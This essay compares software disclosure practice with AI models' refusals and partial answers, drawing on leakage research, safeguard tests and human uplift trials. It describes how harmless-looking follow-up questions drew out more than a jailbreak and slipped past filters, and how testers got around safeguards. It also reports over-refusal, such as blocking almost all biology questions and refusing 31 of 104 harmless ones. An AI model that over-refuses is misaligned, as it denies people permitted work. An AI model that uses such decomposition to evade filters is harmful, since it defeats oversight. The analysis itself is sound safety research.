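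Locks are harder to fix than software. In 2003, a computer security researcher showed that someone with one ordinary key to a building could work out its master key. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system by hand in every building. Locksmiths called the publication irresponsible. Some hazards have no remedy. For example, there is still no vaccine for HIV and no adequate protection against a nuclear bomb.

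In the delay calculation, secrecy helps only because people fix their systems while it lasts. If nobody can fix the hazard, a month of secrecy still prevents attacks for that month, but the danger afterwards is as great as it would have been, so the delay avoids almost none of the long-run exposure.

Only permanent withholding protects people from a hazard that nobody can patch. The software precedent offers little support for withholding permanently, because its rules mostly set an end date, and flaws disclosed cautiously eventually attracted about as many attacks as other flaws. Developers can find a better model in nuclear weapons and influenza research. The Manhattan Project kept its work secret with no release date, and influenza researchers are often more secretive than people who find software flaws.

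Under Project Zero's old rule, the details of a patched flaw became public after 30 days. The developers' published limits on security help have no such schedule, so a model may still refuse to give an unverified user an exploit for a flaw that nearly everyone patched years ago. In that case, the model's limits are stricter than disclosure practice.

### What follow-up questions reveal

A finder writes an advisory once, and every reader gets the same text. Someone talking to a model can keep asking about whatever the first answer left out, so the conversation as a whole can be harmful even if each answer looks harmless.

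Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, proposed a way to measure this. Instead of asking whether any single reply is forbidden, they ask how much the user has learned about a dangerous question. Let p₀ be the probability that the user gave to the correct answer before the conversation, and p₁ the probability afterwards. The "impermissible information leakage" is

p₁ × log(p₁ / p₀).

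The logarithm measures how much the user's confidence has grown. Multiplying by p₁ gives more weight to users who end up nearly certain. A rise from 10 to 90 percent scores about 1.98 with natural logarithms. A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 percent is also ninefold but scores only 0.02, because the user is still less than 1 percent confident.

Suppose the photo viewer has eight parts, and someone wants to know which one contains the flaw. Each reply happens to rule out half of the remaining parts.

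| Replies so far | Probability given to the right part | Total leakage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | 0 |
| 1 | 25% | 0.17 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 3 | 100% | 2.08 |

All three replies are the same kind, but the last leaks eight times as much as the first. How dangerous a reply is depends on what the user already knows, which the model has no access to.

Glukhov and colleagues tested whether questions that each look harmless can draw out dangerous knowledge, using multiple-choice questions on biology and chemistry as a stand-in for that knowledge. A small model acted as the attacker and questioned a larger one whose inputs and outputs were filtered. The harmless-looking questions drew out more information than a standard jailbreak in all four comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in three. With the more successful attacker, average leakage on biology was 0.95, compared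 with 0.43 for the jailbreak. The filter also flagged the harmless-looking questions less often. However, choosing the right answer on a test does not show that someone could cause harm, and the models and filter date from 2024.

They also proved that preventing leakage has a cost. Suppose a developer wants to guarantee that no reply leaks more than a limit ε on average, whatever the user already believes and asks. Over k questions, the limits add up to kε if the replies are independent of one another, and can add up to more if they aren't. One way to keep the guarantee is to give the real answer only some of the time and an empty one otherwise. If the worst possible question would leak L, the model may answer with probability

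t = ε / L,

or always, if ε is larger than L. The average usefulness of the model then falls to the fraction t of what it was.

For example, a developer might allow a total leakage of 1 over ten questions, or 0.1 per question. If a single answer could leak as much as 2, the model could give a real answer only 5 percent of the time, too rarely for any developer to sell it.

A more general result covers every method that meets such a limit. An honest user can still learn a lot about subjects unrelated to the dangerous question. But when the user's question overlaps with the dangerous one, anything that keeps the answer from an attacker also keeps it from the user. Honest users therefore lose useful answers mainly on dual-use questions, which developers designed partial answers to handle.

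A developer can reasonably reply that a safeguard can be worth having without a guarantee against the best possible attacker, which is what the proof concerns. The sum over k questions is also based on the assumption that the model evaluates each question without access to the others, whereas OpenAI looks for misuse across several conversations. In a May 2025 report on its safeguards, Anthropic judged that attackers were unlikely to learn what they need from seemingly harmless questions, because it had designed its classifiers to block such attempts too. Anthropic also assumed that someone building a weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. A developer then has more chances to notice the misuse, although the attacker also has more answers to combine.

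Anthropic's own tests show the trade-off on a small scale. When it retrained a classifier on variations of known attacks, the success rate of later attacks fell from 11 to 0.53 percent, while the rate of wrongly blocked answers on one set of difficult science questions rose from 17.9 to 21.5 percent. This trade-off is much milder than the worst case in the proof.

People can also work out a software exploit by combining separate disclosures. Those who rebuilt the React2Shell exploit had the patch, the advisory and Amazon's firewall rules, none of which contained the whole attack. But they had to work with what others had chosen to publish, while a chatbot's user can ask for the next piece of information.

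### Choosing who gets the answer

AI developers have one advantage over people who publish exploits. They can ask who wants an answer and why, whereas a published exploit reaches attackers and defenders alike.

The advantage applies only to users the developer has checked. Anyone can open an account and ask a question, so giving an answer to unverified users is close to publishing it. Attackers may also get verified access by deception or by stealing a customer's credentials. Anthropic thought such attempts were unlikely to succeed because it vets these customers, monitors their use and sets security requirements for them.

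Private answers also lack some benefits of publication. If a model explains the photo viewer's flaw to one person, the other users don't learn that they need to update, and the vendor is under no pressure to release a patch. Other people can't see a private answer, so they can't correct it the way Davidson publicly corrected the fake React2Shell exploits. A model can make up for some of this by urging the person to report the flaw to the vendor.

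### When another source has the missing step

Omitting a step protects people only until the reader finds it elsewhere. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a "Goldilocks zone" of people who could use a piece of knowledge but couldn't work it out for themselves. Publishing or withholding that knowledge affects them most. This zone shrinks as other models get better at filling gaps, because more people can get the missing step without the first developer's help.

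In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave difficult biology problems to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Some participants could use only the internet, while others could also use several models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at once, as a real attacker could. The models raised accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.4.

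Of the participants with access to models, 89.6 percent gave no sign of trouble with the safeguards. Zhang and colleagues conclude that safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use. That conclusion goes further than their evidence, because a person may not notice when an answer leaves something out. The test problems were also only related to dangerous work, so the developers may never have meant to block them.

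The models gave no advantage on one long virology task, for which both groups had received the key scientific paper. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this paper replaced the search for information, where models would have helped most. The result is weak evidence because refusals and a mistake in the instructions also affected the task, but it fits the idea that an answer adds little when the reader already has a good source.

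Shevlane and Dafoe argue that researchers should ask which decision they would want the whole field to adopt, because otherwise each can point to the others and none will hold back. The same argument can be made to AI developers who would answer everything because another model will supply the withheld step anyway. It is convincing when a few developers control the best models, but it has less force when the information is already in textbooks or when anyone can download and modify the models.

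Sometimes an AI model is the only source of dangerous information. According to The Next Web's *Access versus catastrophe*, Anthropic's tests found that Claude Fable 5 could give someone trying to make a biological weapon capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". When the leading model withholds such information, it protects people until other models catch up. That protection is temporary, but it usually lasts months, which is longer than most disclosure delays.

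### What answers add to a person's ability

Researchers can compare the date a software vulnerability was disclosed with records of attacks, even if the dates are unreliable. No equivalent public record shows what people did after an AI gave them a full answer, a partial answer or a refusal.

The closest equivalent is the developers' own reports of misuse. In its *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026*, Anthropic describes how suspected state groups, criminals and political activists used Claude over six months, and tries to estimate how much the model added to their abilities. These cases are valuable, but Anthropic can report only the misuse it detected and can't observe what the same people would have done without Claude. The Florida radio station WDBO notes that only one case in the report, an attempt to copy a model's abilities, involved the newer Fable or Mythos models. Anthropic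 said its 2025 models were well short of being able to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, but that it could no longer be certain of this for its current models.

Controlled trials are the alternative, and until recently there were hardly any. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) found that only one of seven leading developers, Anthropic, had reported one. Since then, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) has reported a trial in a real laboratory, and *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) has reported one in which participants only wrote attack plans. The table also includes two earlier Anthropic trials that Gupta and colleagues summarize.

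| Trial | Participants | Model access, compared with the internet alone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | 30 experts | Claude 3, with and without safeguards | No significant gain |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 to 10 per group | Claude Opus 4 without safeguards | 2.53 times the score |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Several models with safeguards | Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17% |
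| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Several models without safety classifiers | 5.2% finished the work, compared with 6.6% |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 non-experts | An unreleased model | Material gain in one of four fields |

In Hong and colleagues' trial, participants spent eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus. Their only instruction was safety training and a lesson in using AI models. Access to models didn't significantly increase the share who completed the core tasks, but it seemed to help people get further, since the group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. The pooled estimate of the gain on a typical task was about 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

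This suggests that a novice doing physical work lacks more than written steps. If nearly complete answers helped that little, leaving out part of them can't have prevented much harm in such cases. But the models date from mid-2025, and someone with laboratory experience might have gained more.

Gupta and colleagues similarly found that good instructions did not always lead to better results. In every field, experts judged the model's instruction to be at expert level in at least 19 percent of the assisted plans. But the plans improved materially only in the radiological field. To count as material, the gain had to be statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scale, both for people who planned with the model from the start and for people who used it to revise an earlier plan.

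Amazon, which ran the study with the consultancy Nemesys Insights, then added training and filters aimed at the radiological problem. In a repeat test, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. The result is some of the best available evidence that withholding information can reduce what users achieve. It doesn't show whether partial answers or refusals produced the change, or how much useful information people lost.

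Anthropic's 2024 trial comes closest to the right comparison, because it included versions of the same model with and without safeguards. But it had only 30 people in three groups, so it could detect only a very large difference, and it used Claude 3, which was much weaker than current models. Anthropic's later planning trials compared people who had only the internet with people who also had a model without safeguards. These trials therefore measured the most a model could add, which is useful for deciding whether to have safeguards, but they provide no evidence about partial answers.

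Research on partial answers has mostly not measured what people can do with them. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) includes replies that give general, non-actionable information without mentioning that they withhold anything, but it measures what users think of these replies, not what users can do afterwards. Anthropic compared answers obtained by getting past its safeguards with answers from an unguarded model. Across eight questions, the answers obtained by getting past the safeguards contained on average about 70 percent as many of the expected details, though on one question they contained slightly more. The gap is partly due to the testers moving on as soon as an answer passed. A separate internal trial of one method for getting past the safeguards also suggested that the method made the model considerably less capable. But answers obtained by getting past safeguards aren't the same as partial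 answers that a model was trained to give.

A direct test would give the same task to four groups. One would have only the internet, and each of the other three would also have a different version of the same model, trained to refuse, to answer partially or to answer fully. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends also testing the model on its own, to see whether people add anything to its output. Because testing real attacks would be dangerous, the paper suggests harmless substitute tasks, and separate studies to check whether success on them predicts success on the dangerous ones. Some participants should also get defensive tasks, such as checking a patch, because the argument for partial answers depends on what defenders gain as well as what attackers lose.

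### Three requests

The grades of information used in software disclosure can also describe an AI answer. The table shows which grades the precedent supports in three cases.

| Request | For anyone who asks | For verified users |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw whose patch nearly everyone has installed | Root-cause explanation and a crash-only PoC | Working exploit |
| A flaw in devices that owners rarely patch | Advisory and workarounds | Root-cause explanation, crash-only PoC and, for authorized tests, a working exploit |
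| A physical hazard with no fix | The equivalent of an advisory | Whatever their approved work requires |

Suppose a student asks about the photo viewer's flaw two years after the patch, when 98 percent of copies have it. By then the delay has given users time to install the patch, and under most disclosure rules the full details would have been published long ago. Openwall even encourages finders to publish the exploit within a month. The precedent therefore supports explaining the root cause and supplying a picture that crashes the old version. OpenAI and Anthropic both reserve crash tests for verified users, which is stricter than the precedent requires here.

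The precedent would also support giving everyone a working exploit for an old flaw, but there are two reasons for a model to be more careful than a finder. First, if the viewer has three million users, the 2% still vulnerable amount to 60,000 people. Second, a finder who publishes an old exploit releases one piece of code, while a model that writes them on request can adapt them in the next message, perhaps to a flaw that nobody has patched. A model also can't measure how many copies remain vulnerable, so it would have to rely on published figures or on how the product usually gets its updates.

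**Devices that owners rarely patch.** Suppose the same code runs in digital picture frames that owners have to update by hand, and only 10 percent of the frames get the patch in the first year. At that rate, half would have it after about six and a half years. Withholding the exploit for 30 days would avoid less than 1 percent of the exposure.

Owners can still act on an advisory without knowing anything about the faulty code. They can disconnect the frame from the internet, load only their own pictures onto it, or replace it. The precedent supports telling them which frames are affected, what an attacker could do and how to prevent it. Some disclosure rules, including Anthropic's, already make exceptions for products that are hard to update.

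Withholding the rest offers limited protection, because anyone who can get the patch may be able to use a model to reconstruct the exploit. It still hinders people who lack the skill or patience to adapt an attack to many slightly different devices. There is good reason to give verified access to the frame's manufacturer and companies that test such devices, because they need the root cause and a way to reproduce the flaw. If a user pastes in the faulty code and asks what is wrong, refusing to explain gains little, since the user already knows where to look.

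Some physical hazards have no fix, such as a dangerous pathogen with no vaccine or treatment. If someone asks about such a pathogen, the precedent supports giving the equivalent of an advisory, covering what the pathogen does, how people become infected, which precautions reduce the risk and whom to tell about a suspected case. People can use all of this without knowing how to grow or modify the pathogen.

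The software precedent gives little guidance on the remaining details. It justifies a delay while people install a fix, but here there is nothing to install. The reasons for leaving out the steps are that they would help few defenders and that a mistake would be permanent, since no patch could follow. For the same reasons, follow-up questions deserve more attention here than in the two software cases. Secrecy in nuclear research and in some biology is a closer precedent.

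Extending this caution to a whole subject blocks many harmless questions. When Claude Fable 5 came out, Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions, and according to The Next Web it accepted many false alarms before relaxing the limits in August 2026. Mahato tested an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, on 104 pairs of biology questions, each with a harmless and a suspicious version. The model refused 92 of the suspicious versions and 31 of the harmless ones.

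Even a precise limit would obstruct some defensive work. Developing a live vaccine means growing the pathogen, so a vaccine researcher needs some of the same steps as an attacker. A partial answer that gives the researcher those steps would also help the attacker, so the AI developer has to decide whom to trust.
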